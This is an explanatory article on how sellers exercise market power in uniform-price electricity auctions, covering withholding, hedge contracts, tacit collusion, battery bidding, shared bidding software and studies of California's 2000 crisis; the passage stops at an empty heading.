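# Autonomous bidding agents and market power in wholesale electricity markets

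## How electricity auctions set prices and how sellers can raise them

Owners of power stations and batteries sell electricity in wholesale markets, mostly to the retail companies that supply homes and businesses. Much of this trade goes through auctions. A grid or market operator holds an auction for each short period of the day, which in some places is five minutes long. Bidding software, often called an autobidder, now builds and submits many of the bids. Some of these programs follow fixed rules, while others, called learning agents, change their bidding rules in response to the profits their bids have earned.

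The Australian Energy Regulator attributes a steep rise in the number of revised bids to automation. Its *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) lists manipulation and collusion as risks, and prices that follow market conditions more closely as a possible benefit. Both risks depend on market power, a seller's ability to raise the price profitably above the competitive level. Sellers had market power long before software wrote their bids, and it arises from the way the auction works.

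### The auction

Each seller offers a quantity of electricity and states the lowest price it will accept. The operator ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive, which traders call the merit order or bid stack, and accepts them in that order until they cover demand. Every accepted seller receives the price of the last offer needed, even if it offered to sell for less. Economists call this a uniform-price auction.

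The rule gives a small seller good reason to offer at cost. Staff of the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the rules of Australia's market, explain why in *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*. A plant that costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run and offers at $40 still earns $60 if the price comes out at $60. If it offers at $70 instead, it gains nothing when the price is above $70, and it stands idle when the price is between $40 and $70, losing the margin it could have earned. The argument holds only for a seller that cannot predict or influence the price.

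Larger sellers can often raise the price. Suppose demand in one hour is 950 megawatts (MW) and four sellers offer their full capacity at cost: a wind farm with 300 MW at $0 per megawatt-hour, firm A with 400 MW at $40, firm B with 300 MW at $60 and firm C with 200 MW at $150. Wind and A together cover 700 MW. The operator takes the remaining 250 MW from B, so the price is $60 and C does not run. Firm A earns $20 above cost on each of its 400 megawatt-hours, or $8,000.

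If A holds back 100 MW, wind, A and B can supply only 900 MW, so the operator has to call on C for the last 50 MW and the price rises to $150. A sells less but earns $110 on each of 300 megawatt-hours, or $33,000. Buyers pay $90 more for each of their 950 megawatt-hours, an extra $85,500 in total.

| Seller | Output when A offers everything (MW) | Profit at $60 | Output when A holds back 100 MW | Profit at $150 |
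|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 300 | $18,000 | 300 | $45,000 |
| Firm A | 400 | $8,000 | 300 | $33,000 |
| Firm B | 250 | $0 | 300 | $27,000 |
| Firm C | 0 | $0 | 50 | $0 |

A gains $25,000 from this, while its rivals Wind and B together gain $54,000 without doing anything. Most of what buyers lose is a transfer to sellers. The other $6,500 is wasted because B and C burn more expensive fuel to replace output that A could have produced at $40.

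Firm B has an even simpler option, which is to raise its own offer. It sets the price, and no other offer lies between its $60 and C's $150. If B asks $149, the operator still needs its 250 MW, and B earns $22,250 instead of nothing. In a real market, many other offers usually fill that gap, and a seller that raises its own soon loses its place to the next in line. How much a seller can gain therefore depends largely on how steeply the bid stack rises just beyond the level of demand, which changes from hour to hour.

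### Why electricity is prone to this

According to *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets* (Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues, 2025), electricity sellers often have market power because demand hardly responds to price, little electricity can be stored, and power lines have limited capacity.

The example depends on all three. Buyers took 950 MW whether the price was $60 or $150. If they had cut their use by slightly more than 50 MW once the price passed $60, the operator would not have needed C, the price would have stayed at $60, and A would have lost $2,000. Most consumers have no reason to make such a cut, because their retail tariff does not change with the hourly price.

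Storage can have the same effect from the supply side. A 60 MW battery offering at $65 would have replaced C and held the price at $65. A would then have made $7,500, less than it started with. Batteries are becoming more common in California and Australia.

When power lines are full, the market shrinks to a smaller area. For example, a city that uses 300 MW but can bring in only 200 MW over its lines needs the other 100 MW from its one local power station, however much cheap wind power is available elsewhere. The station's owner is then a pivotal supplier, meaning that demand cannot be met without its capacity, and only a regulated price cap or some other rule limits the price it can charge. This may last an hour and end when the lines are no longer full. According to AEMC, congestion in Australia creates intermittent market power within a region.

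For these reasons, a seller's market share is a poor guide to its power over price. Xu and colleagues stress that a seller can profit from withholding even when neither its market share nor the quantity it withholds is large. Firm A's 100 MW was about a twelfth of the capacity on offer.

A high price is also a poor sign of market power. If demand in the example were 1,010 MW and every seller offered all its capacity at cost, the operator would still need C, and the price would be $150 without anyone exercising market power. That price would cover C's fuel and leave the cheaper plants a margin towards their fixed costs. Over time, such margins pay for new plants.

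### Withholding, alone and together

Keeping profitable capacity out of the market, as firm A did, is called withholding. The *Guidance on the application of REMIT*, published by the EU's agency for energy regulators (ACER), distinguishes two forms of it. REMIT is the EU regulation against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets. In physical withholding, the owner does not offer available capacity at any price, for instance by declaring a working unit out of order. In economic withholding, the owner offers the capacity at a price that is at or above the market price and does not reflect its cost, so the operator leaves it unused. Firm A could withhold its 100 MW physically by leaving it out of its bid, or economically by offering it at $500, and the market price would be $150 in both cases.

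ACER counts it as withholding whether sellers act independently or in collaboration, but the difference matters a great deal for what software might change. Firm A acted alone. Its move was profitable within the hour and required only that B and C keep bidding as before.

If a fifth seller, firm D, joins the example with 300 MW at the same $60 cost as firm B, firm A can no longer raise the price. If A holds back 100 MW, B and D have enough capacity to replace it, so the price stays at $60 and A's profit falls by $2,000. B cannot raise the price alone either, because D would supply whatever B priced too high.

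But suppose B and D both ask $140 and share the 250 MW that wind and A leave over. Each sells 125 MW and earns $10,000 an hour instead of nothing. Either could earn more by undercutting the other. If D asked $139, it would sell all 250 MW and earn $19,750 an hour, so in a single auction it would have good reason to do so. If the same firms meet in repeated auctions, D may keep asking $140 because it expects B to respond to a lower price by going back to $60, which would leave both with nothing.

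That is tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Whether that expectation can last depends partly on how often the firms interact and how much they can see of each other's bids. If the managers of B and D agree on $140 over the telephone, they have formed an explicit cartel. AEMC includes written and oral agreements in that category, as well as any "meeting of the minds" between the parties.

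The auction record might show two offers at $140 in both cases. It might look much the same if B and D had each raised its offer independently, wrongly thinking that the other had a unit out of service. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know why the sellers bid as they did.

### Hedge contracts

So far firm A has sold everything at the auction price, but real generators seldom do. They use hedge contracts to fix the price of much of their output months or years ahead, which can make withholding unprofitable.

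Suppose A has already sold 350 MW of its output under contract at $60. If it offers all its capacity, the auction price is $60 as before. A delivers 350 MW under the contract and sells the other 50 MW at auction, and its profit is still $8,000. If it withholds 100 MW, it produces only 300 MW and must buy the missing 50 MW at the higher auction price that its withholding caused. It receives $21,000 under the contract, spends $12,000 on fuel and pays $7,500 for the missing power, which leaves a profit of $1,500, or $6,500 less than if it had offered all its capacity.

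In general, write *P* for the auction price, *q* for the seller's output, *h* for the quantity it has hedged, *F* for the contract price and *c* for its cost per megawatt-hour. Its profit is then

*P* × (*q* − *h*) + *F* × *h* − *c* × *q*.

The auction price affects the seller's profit only on *q* − *h*, the output it has not already sold. In the example, withholding raises *P* by $90, which A earns on 300 − *h* megawatt-hours, and costs A $2,000 in lost margin. Withholding is therefore profitable if A has hedged less than about 278 MW. Above that level, A earns more by offering all its output.

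A company that produces less than it has sold ahead gains from a low price. Firm B produces 250 MW in the competitive outcome. If it has sold 300 MW ahead, it has to buy 50 MW at $60. It could instead offer 260 MW at $0. The operator would then need only 390 MW from A, A's offer would set the price at $40, and B would buy 40 MW at that price. B would lose money on its own generation, but its total cost of covering the contract would fall from $18,000 to $17,200. Xu and colleagues treat producing at a loss to lower the price as an abuse of market power in its own right. They also explain that the incentive keeps changing direction because forward contracts commonly cover a flat quantity over a month or a year, while a plant's output varies by the hour. A company that has hedged almost all of its output over the year is still nearly always over-hedged or under-hedged in any given hour.

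Evidence that hedging has this effect in practice goes back to the start of Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM), which covers the eastern and southern states. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Hedge Contracts on Bidding Behavior*, Wolak (2001) modelled how a generator's contracts should alter its most profitable bids, and applied the model to one major participant's bids and contracts from the market's first three months. The best bidding strategy was sensitive to the quantity hedged, and Wolak concluded that hedge contracts were an effective curb on market power in a young market. The study covers one firm over a short period, but it is rare in using the firm's actual contracts, because companies do not publish their hedge positions. The Australian regulator did not use compulsory powers to collect contract data until 2025.

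This protection is weaker under some contracts than others. A swap fixes the price for a given quantity, while a cap compensates the buyer only when the auction price rises above a stated level. AEMC notes that a generator that has sold a cap at $300 still gains from every increase up to $300. Such a cap would therefore not have deterred firm A from raising the price to $150.

Contracts also expire, and AEMC expects sustained high auction prices to raise the price of new ones, which weakens the restraint over time. If A withholds in 100 hours of the year while 350 MW of its output is hedged, it gives up $650,000 but raises the year's average price by about $1 per MWh. If buyers expect the same again and pay $1 per MWh more for next year's contracts, A collects about $3 million extra on its 350 MW. Buyers may recognise that A's withholding raised the price, or find another seller. AEMC judges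 that, on balance, contracts still dampen the risk because generators value the certainty of revenue they bring.

Companies that own both power stations and a retail business are in a similar position to a hedged generator, because they have promised customers electricity at a set price and must obtain it whatever the auction price is.

### What stored energy costs

The examples above all assume that each plant's running cost is known. An outsider can estimate this cost for a gas or coal plant from the price of fuel and the plant's efficiency. For a battery, which burns no fuel, the relevant cost is the opportunity cost, meaning what it could earn by selling the same energy later. What the owner paid to charge the battery is already spent, so it does not determine the price at which the owner should sell.

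Suppose a battery holds 100 megawatt-hours, which its owner bought at midday for $20 each. At four in the afternoon the price is $120, and the owner expects it to reach $200 at seven. Selling at four would be profitable, but the owner expects to make $8,000 more by waiting, so even an owner with no influence over the price would refuse $120. Waiting also helps buyers, because the energy replaces more expensive plants at seven than it would have at four. The battery's sale is only delayed, whereas a thermal plant that stays idle for an hour loses that hour's output.

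Battery owners in California have another reason to bid this way. When the real-time software of the grid operator, CAISO, schedules batteries, it looks ahead 65 minutes in the five-minute market and at most two hours in the fifteen-minute market, according to CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025). If prices spike in mid-afternoon, the software may therefore empty a battery before the evening peak. The owner can prevent this by including the value of the evening sale in its bid. Many owners must also offer their batteries' full contracted capacity under a programme that pays them to be available, so they cannot save energy by offering less. CAISO's market monitors observe that these owners manage their opportunity cost through price instead, and may ask far more than they paid to charge, especially early in the day.

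That looks like economic withholding. ACER's definition avoids the confusion by counting opportunity cost as part of marginal cost, for both batteries and reservoir hydropower. It does the same for capacity that could earn more in another market. But an opportunity cost is a forecast. An owner who sees an even chance of $50 or $350 at seven o'clock is right to bid $200, the average, at four. If the seven o'clock price is $50, the earlier bid will look like an attempt to withhold energy. An owner who also runs a large gas plant might make the same $200 bid to keep the battery from lowering the price the gas plant receives at four.

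A high bid alone therefore does not prove market power, even when it comes from a conventional plant. AEMC describes the typical competitive bid of an Australian generator as three clusters of offers: one near the lowest permitted price to keep the plant running, one near its running cost, and one near the price cap to earn rare extreme prices on output that no contract covers. AER likewise cautions that some conduct that looks like market power may be an efficient response to market conditions or a plant's technical needs. Before drawing conclusions, it checks whether underlying supply conditions can explain a change in offers.

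### How the three markets differ

California, Europe and Australia all use uniform-price auctions but arrange them differently. California's operator holds a day-ahead auction that schedules all 24 hours of the next day together, then real-time auctions at fifteen-minute and five-minute intervals. It calculates a separate price for each location on the grid, so when a power line is full, prices differ between its two ends.

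Most European countries take part in one day-ahead auction, the Single Day-Ahead Coupling (SDAC), in which an algorithm called Euphemia matches offers and demand across borders and sets a price for each zone. On 30 September 2025, the auction moved from hourly to quarter-hourly prices, except in Ireland (SDAC, 2025). After the auction, companies adjust their positions in continuous intraday trading, which has no common clearing price. A deal takes place whenever a buy order matches a sell order, and traders can see the anonymous orders as they arrive. In Germany, the day-ahead auction accounted for about two-thirds of traded volume in 2024, according to Xu and colleagues.

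Australia's NEM uses a single real-time auction, which sets a price for each of five regions every five minutes. Prices can range from −$1,000 per megawatt-hour to a cap, which has been $23,200 since July 2026. Each generator sets ten price bands the day before and divides its capacity among them. It cannot change the bands during the day, but it can rebid to move capacity between them until shortly before each auction. Firm A could withhold 100 MW within minutes by moving it from its $40 band to one near the cap, and could move it back for the next auction.

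## What theory predicts for repeated auctions, batteries and shared software

The same sellers bid against each other in repeated auctions, which Australia holds every five minutes. Economists use the theory of repeated games to work out when the prospect of future auctions will stop a seller from undercutting a price that suits it and its rivals.

### The condition for tacit collusion

Suppose a seller earns $10,000 in each auction while it and its rivals keep the price high. It can earn $16,000 once by undercutting them, but they will compete from the next auction on, and it will then earn $4,000 each time. Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, δ, the value the seller puts today on a dollar earned at the next auction.

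Keeping the price high is worth 10,000 ÷ (1 − δ) in total. Undercutting is worth 16,000 now plus 4,000 × δ ÷ (1 − δ) later. Collusion can last if the first sum is at least as large as the second, which means that

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ (deviation profit − competitive profit).

With these numbers the threshold is 6,000 ÷ 12,000, or 0.5, so the seller will keep to the high price if a dollar earned at the next auction is worth at least 50 cents to it now. For firms B and D, which could share the market at $140, the threshold is 0.49.

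Real firms are far more patient than that. At an interest rate of 10% a year and with 288 auctions a day, δ is about 0.999999. If rivals took a day to respond, the seller could undercut them 288 times first, but δ measured from one day to the next would still be 0.9997. Undercutting would become the better choice only if rivals took about seven years to respond.

Impatience therefore almost never prevents collusion. Detecting a rival's undercutting is harder, because the price also falls when the wind picks up or demand drops. Sellers that retaliate after every low price will repeatedly start price wars when no rival has undercut them, but tolerating low prices makes secret undercutting profitable. AEMC staff list frequent interaction and visible strategies among the features that make a market prone to collusion, since both help sellers spot and punish price cuts. They expect learning algorithms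 to spot and punish cuts faster than people do, and to use rapid rebids to test how rivals respond. They also argue that a program's code commits its owner to a strategy, which makes the owner's bidding easier for rivals to predict.

### Uniform pricing and pay-as-bid

The auction's payment rule affects how much a seller can gain by undercutting. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions* (Fabra, 2003) compares the uniform-price auction with the pay-as-bid auction, in which each accepted seller receives its own offer price. England and Wales had recently switched from uniform pricing to pay-as-bid, and the UK authorities expected the change to reduce manipulation and lower prices. In Fabra's model, uniform pricing makes collusion easier, which supports the authorities' suspicion of it.

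The model has two firms with equal capacity and no running costs, and buyers who take less power as the price rises. Suppose each firm has 40 MW, and buyers take 100 MW at a price of zero and 1 MW less for every extra dollar. The firms' combined earnings are highest at a price of $50, when buyers take 50 MW and pay $2,500 an hour.

In a pay-as-bid auction, both firms have to ask $50 to collect that sum. Each sells 25 MW and earns $1,250. Either could ask a cent less, sell all 40 MW and earn almost $2,000. If collusion broke down, each would earn $900 on average, which is the most a firm can make from the demand left after its rival sells 40 MW. The threshold for δ is 750 ÷ 1,100, or 0.68.

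Under uniform pricing the firms can do better by bidding differently, with one asking $50 and the other $10. The low bidder sells its full 40 MW at $50 and earns $2,000, so it has nothing to gain from a change. The high bidder sells the remaining 10 MW and earns $500. Undercutting would not help it, because it would have to bid below $10 and its rival's offer would then set the price at $10. Its best alternative is to ask $30, sell 30 MW and earn $900, a gain of $400. If the firms swap places at the next auction, it will earn $2,000 there, which is $1,100 more than in a price war, so it keeps to the arrangement if δ is at least 400 ÷ 1,100, or 0.36.

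The $10 offer is a deterrent that costs the low bidder nothing. In a pay-as-bid auction, the firm would receive $10 instead of $50.

Fabra's ranking holds strictly only when neither firm could meet all of demand alone and the firms are not patient enough to sustain the monopoly price under both rules. In a five-minute market, any realistic δ is far above both thresholds, 0.68 and 0.36, so the payment rule hardly matters if patience is the only consideration. A rule that weakens the temptation to undercut could still help sellers who detect price cuts late or are unsure whether they happened, but the model does not cover such uncertainty. Its firms see only the market price and their own sales, but they can recognise cheating from these because they know demand.

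Fabra also notes that collusion is harder for market monitors to detect under uniform pricing, because it involves unequal offers and shifting market shares, which also arise when firms compete. In a pay-as-bid auction, identical offers can reveal collusion. *Tacit collusion and capacity withholding in repeated uniform price auctions* extends the comparison to firms that choose how much to offer as well as the price. For some discount factors, firms can again sustain the monopoly outcome only under uniform pricing, and they may have to withhold capacity to do so.

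AEMC staff argue the opposite, that Australia's uniform pricing lowers the risk of collusion, and credit the argument to a 1962 article by Goldstein on auctions of US Treasury bills. Under pay-as-bid, the best offer is just below the highest one that the operator will accept. Each bidder therefore wants to know what the others will bid, and has a reason to exchange information with them. Under uniform pricing, a small bidder can offer at cost without knowing anything about its rivals.

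That argument suits bidders who are too small to move the price and would collude mainly to obtain information. AEMC staff themselves attach the condition that a generator can neither predict its rivals' offers nor collude to set them. Fabra assumes two large sellers who already know each other's capacity and costs and want to raise the price. Those assumptions are closer to a market where a few large sellers face each other every five minutes.

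### High prices without collusion

In Fabra's model, buyers use less when the price rises, but electricity buyers mostly don't, at least within the hour. When demand is fixed, a high price may arise even in a single auction. Suppose the same two firms face a fixed demand of 60 MW and a price cap of $100. One offers its 40 MW at zero and the other asks $100. The first earns $4,000 an hour, and the second earns $2,000 on the remaining 20 MW. If the second asked less, it would sell the same 20 MW at a lower price. Neither firm has a reason to change its offer, even if they never meet again. According to Fabra, fixed demand allows the monopoly outcome in a single uniform-price auction under a wide range of conditions.

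Real sellers can submit several price steps, which together form a rough curve. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, describes supply-function competition as the standard framework for such auctions. In this theory, which goes back to Klemperer and Meyer (1989), each firm submits a curve of prices and quantities before it knows what demand will be. It chooses the curve based on its residual demand, which is the demand left after its rivals have supplied their share.

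If the firm raises the price by $1, it earns $1 more on every megawatt-hour it still sells, but it loses its margin on whatever its rivals now supply in its place. For a firm that sells 200 MW and whose rivals add 10 MW for each extra dollar, the two effects balance at a margin of $20. If the rivals add only 4 MW, they balance at $50. In general,

*P* − *c* = *q* ÷ *r*,

where *P* is the price, *c* the cost of one more megawatt-hour, *q* the firm's output and *r* the number of megawatts by which its residual demand shrinks when the price rises by $1. For a firm with hedge contracts, *q* − *h* takes the place of *q*, as before.

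These markups reinforce each other. When one firm submits a steeper curve, it adds less output for each extra dollar, so its rivals face a smaller *r* and raise their own margins. This can happen without any firm remembering earlier auctions or threatening its rivals. The theory also often permits several equilibria, some with much higher prices than others. Bidding programs that each learned to respond to their own residual demand could therefore raise prices without colluding, so a large markup does not show whether they colluded.

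### Batteries that sell less at the peak

A battery owner with market power can raise the price by changing when it sells. Suppose the batteries in a small region hold 100 megawatt-hours, which they can sell at seven or eight in the evening. Without battery sales, the price would be $200 at seven and $120 at eight. Each megawatt-hour the batteries sell lowers that hour's price by $1.

Competing owners would sell at seven as long as the price was higher then than at eight, until it was $110 in both hours. An owner who controlled all the batteries would also consider how each extra sale lowers the price of its other sales. It would move 20 megawatt-hours of sales from seven to eight and earn $800 more. If it also had a gas plant that sold 100 MW at seven only, it would move another 25 megawatt-hours. The batteries would then earn $1,250 less than under the previous plan, but the plant would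 earn $2,500 more.

| Who controls the batteries | Sold at seven (MWh) | Price at seven | Sold at eight (MWh) | Price at eight | Battery revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing owners | 90 | $110 | 10 | $110 | $11,000 |
| One owner | 70 | $130 | 30 | $90 | $11,800 |
| One owner with a 100 MW gas plant | 45 | $155 | 55 | $65 | $10,550 |

The batteries sell 100 megawatt-hours in every case, so a monitor that added up the evening's output would see no withholding.

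In *Storing power*, Andrés-Cerezo and Fabra (2023) analyse these ownership arrangements in a general model and find that consumers and society as a whole do worst when one firm has market power in both storage and generation. In the working-paper version, Fabra and Andrés-Cerezo (2020) show that a storage monopolist also spreads out its purchases, to avoid raising the price it pays for charging, and builds too little storage. If only the generators have market power, they push up peak prices, which makes storage more profitable and leads competing storage firms to build too much of it.

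*Bidding strategies for energy storage players in 100% renewable electricity market* (Abate, Keles and colleagues, 2025) examines how many owners it takes to remove this power. It models western Denmark with the wind and solar capacity planned for 2030 and no other flexible plants. Each storage owner chooses how much to charge and discharge in each hour of a typical winter and summer day, given what the others do. The model recalculates each owner's best schedule in turn until the schedules stop changing. For comparison, in a second model a central planner runs all the storage for the benefit of buyers and sellers together.

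A single owner withheld energy, and the price peaked at about €30 per megawatt-hour. With two owners, the peak fell to €25, and on the winter day the batteries charged in eight hours instead of three. With three owners, prices and battery use were almost the same as under the planner. Abate and colleagues put the remaining loss at less than 1% of total welfare, but that figure is not very informative because total welfare in their model is at least €500 million a day and all the storage together adds at most about €0.2 million. Unmet demand is a better guide, and it kept falling noticeably until there were four to six owners.

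Abate and colleagues also varied the amount of storage under the planner. The benefits grew quickly up to about one and a half times the baseline capacity and hardly at all beyond two and a half times. They expect more capacity to also increase competition between owners, which would shrink their margins and could discourage further building.

The model leaves out transmission congestion, which can make a battery pivotal in a small area, and owners' responses to one another's past behaviour. Both would increase an owner's market power. The result that about three owners are enough therefore applies to owners who act alone and make their own decisions. If all three gave control of their batteries to one program that maximised their joint profit, the market would behave as if it had a single owner.

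### When rivals share software

A software provider can affect prices without going that far. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party’s Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) studies a provider that sells pricing software to competing firms and wants only to maximize its fee income. The firms have no agreement with one another. They buy the software to vary their prices with demand, which they cannot observe themselves. A firm may ignore the recommended price, but the provider then refuses to serve it again.

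Each firm sells *a* − *b* × (own price) + *d* × (average rival price), where *a* varies with demand. If firms designed their own software, they would raise the price by 1 ÷ (2*b* − *dθ*) for each unit increase in *a*, where *θ* is the share of firms that use software. If a common provider supplied the software and its customers cared about future profits, the increase would be larger, at nearly 1 ÷ (2*b* − 2*dθ*). For example, suppose *b* = 1, *d* = 0.5, there are no running costs, and demand is equally likely to be weak (*a* = 60) or strong (*a* = 120). If all firms use software, they charge $40 and $80 when they design their own, and about $30 and $90 when they use the common provider's.

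The average price is $60 in both cases because a higher average would reduce what firms would pay to subscribe. A firm without the software could undercut the subscribers, and its profit would rise by more than theirs. Larger price swings do not have this drawback, because a firm without the software cannot tell when demand is strong. The swings grow as more firms subscribe and as demand changes more often, which makes the result relevant to five-minute markets.

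Buyers still lose if they use more when the price is high. If they took 1,200 megawatt-hours in the strong hour and 800 in the weak one regardless of price, they would pay $132,000 instead of $128,000. In Harrington's earlier version of the model, published in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, consumers lose and industry profit rises. The effect is larger for products that are closer substitutes, and units of electricity at the same place and time are perfect substitutes.

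The reassuring finding that the average is unchanged depends on outsiders being able to undercut while knowing less than subscribers. Harrington and Ortner do not dispute that a provider and its customers could raise the average if they colluded. Harrington had worked for a defendant in a lawsuit over such software, though according to the paper, nobody connected with the case funded it.

Providers may also pool their customers' data. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) compares software that may use data on rivals' demand with software that may not. Pooling makes each firm's price respond more strongly to its own and its rivals' demand, and makes prices move together. Pooling harms consumers more when one provider designs all the software than when each firm designs its own. Total welfare, which includes the firms' profits, falls in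 the first case but rises in the second.

Shared information can also increase competition. In Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol (2026), *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, firms with limited capacity compete harder when they know how full their rivals are. The gains from collusion also shrink as the firms fill up, because a nearly full firm cannot take many of its rivals' customers. This is only partly good news for electricity markets, because a generator whose rivals have no spare capacity is pivotal and can raise prices without colluding.

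Eschenbaum applies simplified versions of the two provider models to batteries. When a provider's forecast of evening scarcity rises, stored energy is worth more, so the software raises the bids of every battery that uses it, including those of rival owners. This happens even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately.

The provider's market share matters because batteries that use the same forecast make the same error. Suppose each forecast of the evening price is typically wrong by $30. If ten equal batteries use independent forecasts, many of the errors cancel out and the average error is typically about $9.50, compared with $30 if they all use the same forecast. In Eschenbaum's model, concentrating the batteries among fewer providers leaves the average price unchanged, but prices vary more and follow scarcity more closely, so consumers pay the highest prices in the hours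 when they use the most electricity.

Bids that move together are therefore not evidence that a provider coordinates its customers. When a sale would benefit one owner but lower the price for the provider's other customers, software that serves each owner alone makes the sale, while software that maximises joint profit may not. Eschenbaum finds some Australian batteries passing up such sales.

### Whether real software finds these strategies

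When the discount-factor condition holds, sellers can sustain collusion once they have reached it, but the condition does not show how they would reach it. Competing in every auction is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, and so are many prices between the competitive and collusive levels. The firms in Fabra's model have to know whose turn it is to bid low. Two managers could agree on that by telephone, but programs that do not communicate would have to learn it by trial and error while demand, wind and each other's bids kept changing.

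Much of the concern about algorithms comes from work on Q-learning, in which a program learns from experience how much each action is worth in each situation. Less is known about how outside developers design the pricing algorithms they sell to firms. Ershov and Lyons studied this in *Managing Algorithm Development among Third Party Contractors* by collecting algorithms from freelance programmers and a language model. Fluence, which sells the Mosaic bidding software, told an Australian consultation that the bidding systems in the NEM are "fundamentally different" from the pricing algorithms AEMC staff had cited. Fluence has a commercial interest in the matter and was arguing that the law on market misconduct did not need strengthening.

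If Fluence is right, its argument counts mainly against strategies built on retaliation. A program that only forecasts prices and maximises one owner's profit can still sell less at the peak if its forecast includes the effect of the battery's own sales on prices. Batteries whose programs share a forecast would still raise their bids together.

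## Withholding measured from market data in California and Germany

Studies of California in 1998–2000 and Germany in 2019–2024 found that power companies left profitable plants idle in a pattern that fits market power. The companies did not need learning agents to do this. The studies also show that withholding is hard for outsiders to prove, even when people write the bids.

### The competitive benchmark

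Researchers first estimate the running cost of each plant. A gas plant that burns 10 million British thermal units (Btu) per megawatt-hour, at $5 per million Btu, spends $50 on fuel. If it also emits a pound of nitrogen oxides, and a permit for that pound costs $10, its cost is $60 plus a little for maintenance. The permit counts even if the owner got it free, because the owner could have sold it. Researchers then rank the plants by cost and allow for breakdowns. The competitive benchmark price is the cost of the plant that would have met the last of the demand.

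Researchers then compare the benchmark with what happened. In the earlier example with four sellers, an outsider who knew the costs would calculate a price of $60, observe $150, and find that firm A had left 100 MW idle that could have run at a profit. Because a broken turbine could leave the same gap, researchers also check whether the gaps are larger for the sellers and hours for which withholding was profitable. If A left capacity idle mainly when it was unhedged and the bid stack was steep, breakdowns would be an unlikely explanation.

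### California, 1998 to 2000

California opened its market in April 1998. The large utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants to AES, Reliant, Duke, Southern (later Mirant) and Dynegy. None of the five held more than 22% of the fossil-fuelled capacity. Most electricity changed hands in a day-ahead uniform-price auction, where the average price rose from $26 per megawatt-hour in June 1999 to $132 in June 2000.

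Market power was only one cause of California's high prices. Gas became more expensive, demand grew and neighbouring states sent less power. Around Los Angeles, the price of nitrogen oxide permits rose from $1–2 a pound in early 2000 to about $35 in late August. The utilities had to buy nearly all their power in short-term markets and resell it at a regulated price of roughly $60 a megawatt-hour, so their customers had no reason to use less. One utility went bankrupt, and the exchange that ran the auction closed in January 2001.

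To separate these causes, Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, calculated a competitive price for every hour from June 1998 to October 2000. For each hour, they simulated random plant breakdowns 100 times and averaged the resulting prices. They kept hydroelectric and nuclear output at actual levels and used importers' bids to estimate how much imports would have fallen at a lower price.

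| June to October | Actual spending | Spending at competitive prices | Share due to market power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.67 billion | $1.25 billion | 25% |
| 1999 | $2.04 billion | $1.66 billion | 19% |
| 2000 | $8.98 billion | $4.53 billion | 50% |

Market power accounted for 59% of the increase in spending from 1999 to 2000, and higher production costs accounted for 21%. The remaining 20% was extra margin that the cheaper plants would have earned even in a competitive market. Of the $4.45 billion that buyers overpaid in 2000, about $350 million went to needlessly expensive production, and the rest was a transfer to sellers.

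Sellers behaved much the same in 2000 as in the other two years. For a given level of demand on California's fossil-fuelled plants, percentage markups were similar in all three years. But in late summer, average demand on those plants rose from 5,690 MW in 1999 to 10,007 MW in 2000, largely because imports fell by almost half. Sellers therefore had many more hours when withholding was profitable. Costs were also higher, so the same percentage markup brought in more dollars.

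These estimates do not identify who withheld. *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (Joskow and Kahn, 2002) addresses that question using the output of individual plants. Southern California Edison, a utility that had to buy at these prices, commissioned the research. Joskow and Kahn selected hours when the price was high enough for almost every gas plant to run at a profit. June 2000 had 96 such hours without congestion on the lines from south to north. The table shows average output in southern California in those hours.

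| Company | Capacity (MW) | Output (MW) | Share of capacity unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES/Williams | 3,967 | 2,735 | 31% |
| Dynegy | 2,834 | 1,492 | 47% |
| Reliant | 3,790 | 2,492 | 34% |
| Duke | 717 | 675 | 6% |

Together the four companies left 3,913 MW unused. The grid operator pays some plants to stand by as reserves, which could explain at most 1,326 MW, leaving almost 2,600 MW unexplained. The gap was about 2,200 MW in July, 1,600 MW in August and 2,600 MW in September. Joskow and Kahn estimated that when demand is high, losing only 1,000 MW could raise the cost of the last plant needed by more than half. In northern California, reserves could account for all the unused capacity, so they drew no conclusion there.

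Duke is the most informative case. It had apparently sold about 90% of its potential output in advance, so it had little to gain from a higher auction price, and it ran at 97% of its statewide capacity in the June hours. The theory of hedging predicts this behaviour, although one company is a small sample.

### Independent withholding or collusion

Several companies may withhold at once without colluding. Puller (2007), in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market*, compared actual prices with three benchmarks. Under competitive pricing, all five companies supply power at cost. Under joint monopoly, they restrict output to maximise their combined profit, as a cartel would. Cournot competition falls between these two, with each company choosing the output that maximises its own profit, taking its rivals' output as given.

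Suppose each of the five companies sells 2,000 MW, and all other suppliers together add 100 MW for every dollar the price rises. As before, the most profitable margin is output divided by that response. This gives $20 for a company that considers only its own 2,000 MW and $100 for a cartel that counts all 10,000 MW. An economist who knows output, costs and the response of other suppliers can therefore use the size of the margin to tell a cartel from companies acting independently.

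Puller estimated that response from data for 5 to 6 p.m. each day. Actual prices were very close to the Cournot level and far below the joint monopoly level. The companies became slightly less competitive in the second half of 2000, but changes in cost and demand explained more of the price rise. Two colluding companies and three competitive ones could have produced the same average price, so Puller also tested each company separately. The results generally fitted Cournot competition, with no sign that some of the five had colluded.

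This does not rule out weaker coordination. California's sellers submitted supply curves, and the Cournot price is an upper limit for sellers who bid that way and act independently. Puller's basic model also leaves out hedge contracts. A hedged company acting alone would withhold less than the model assumes, so the same price would imply less competitive conduct. *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand* (2007), a paper published by the consultancy Brattle Group, argues that California's suppliers coordinated in 2000.

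### The dispute over constraints and scarcity

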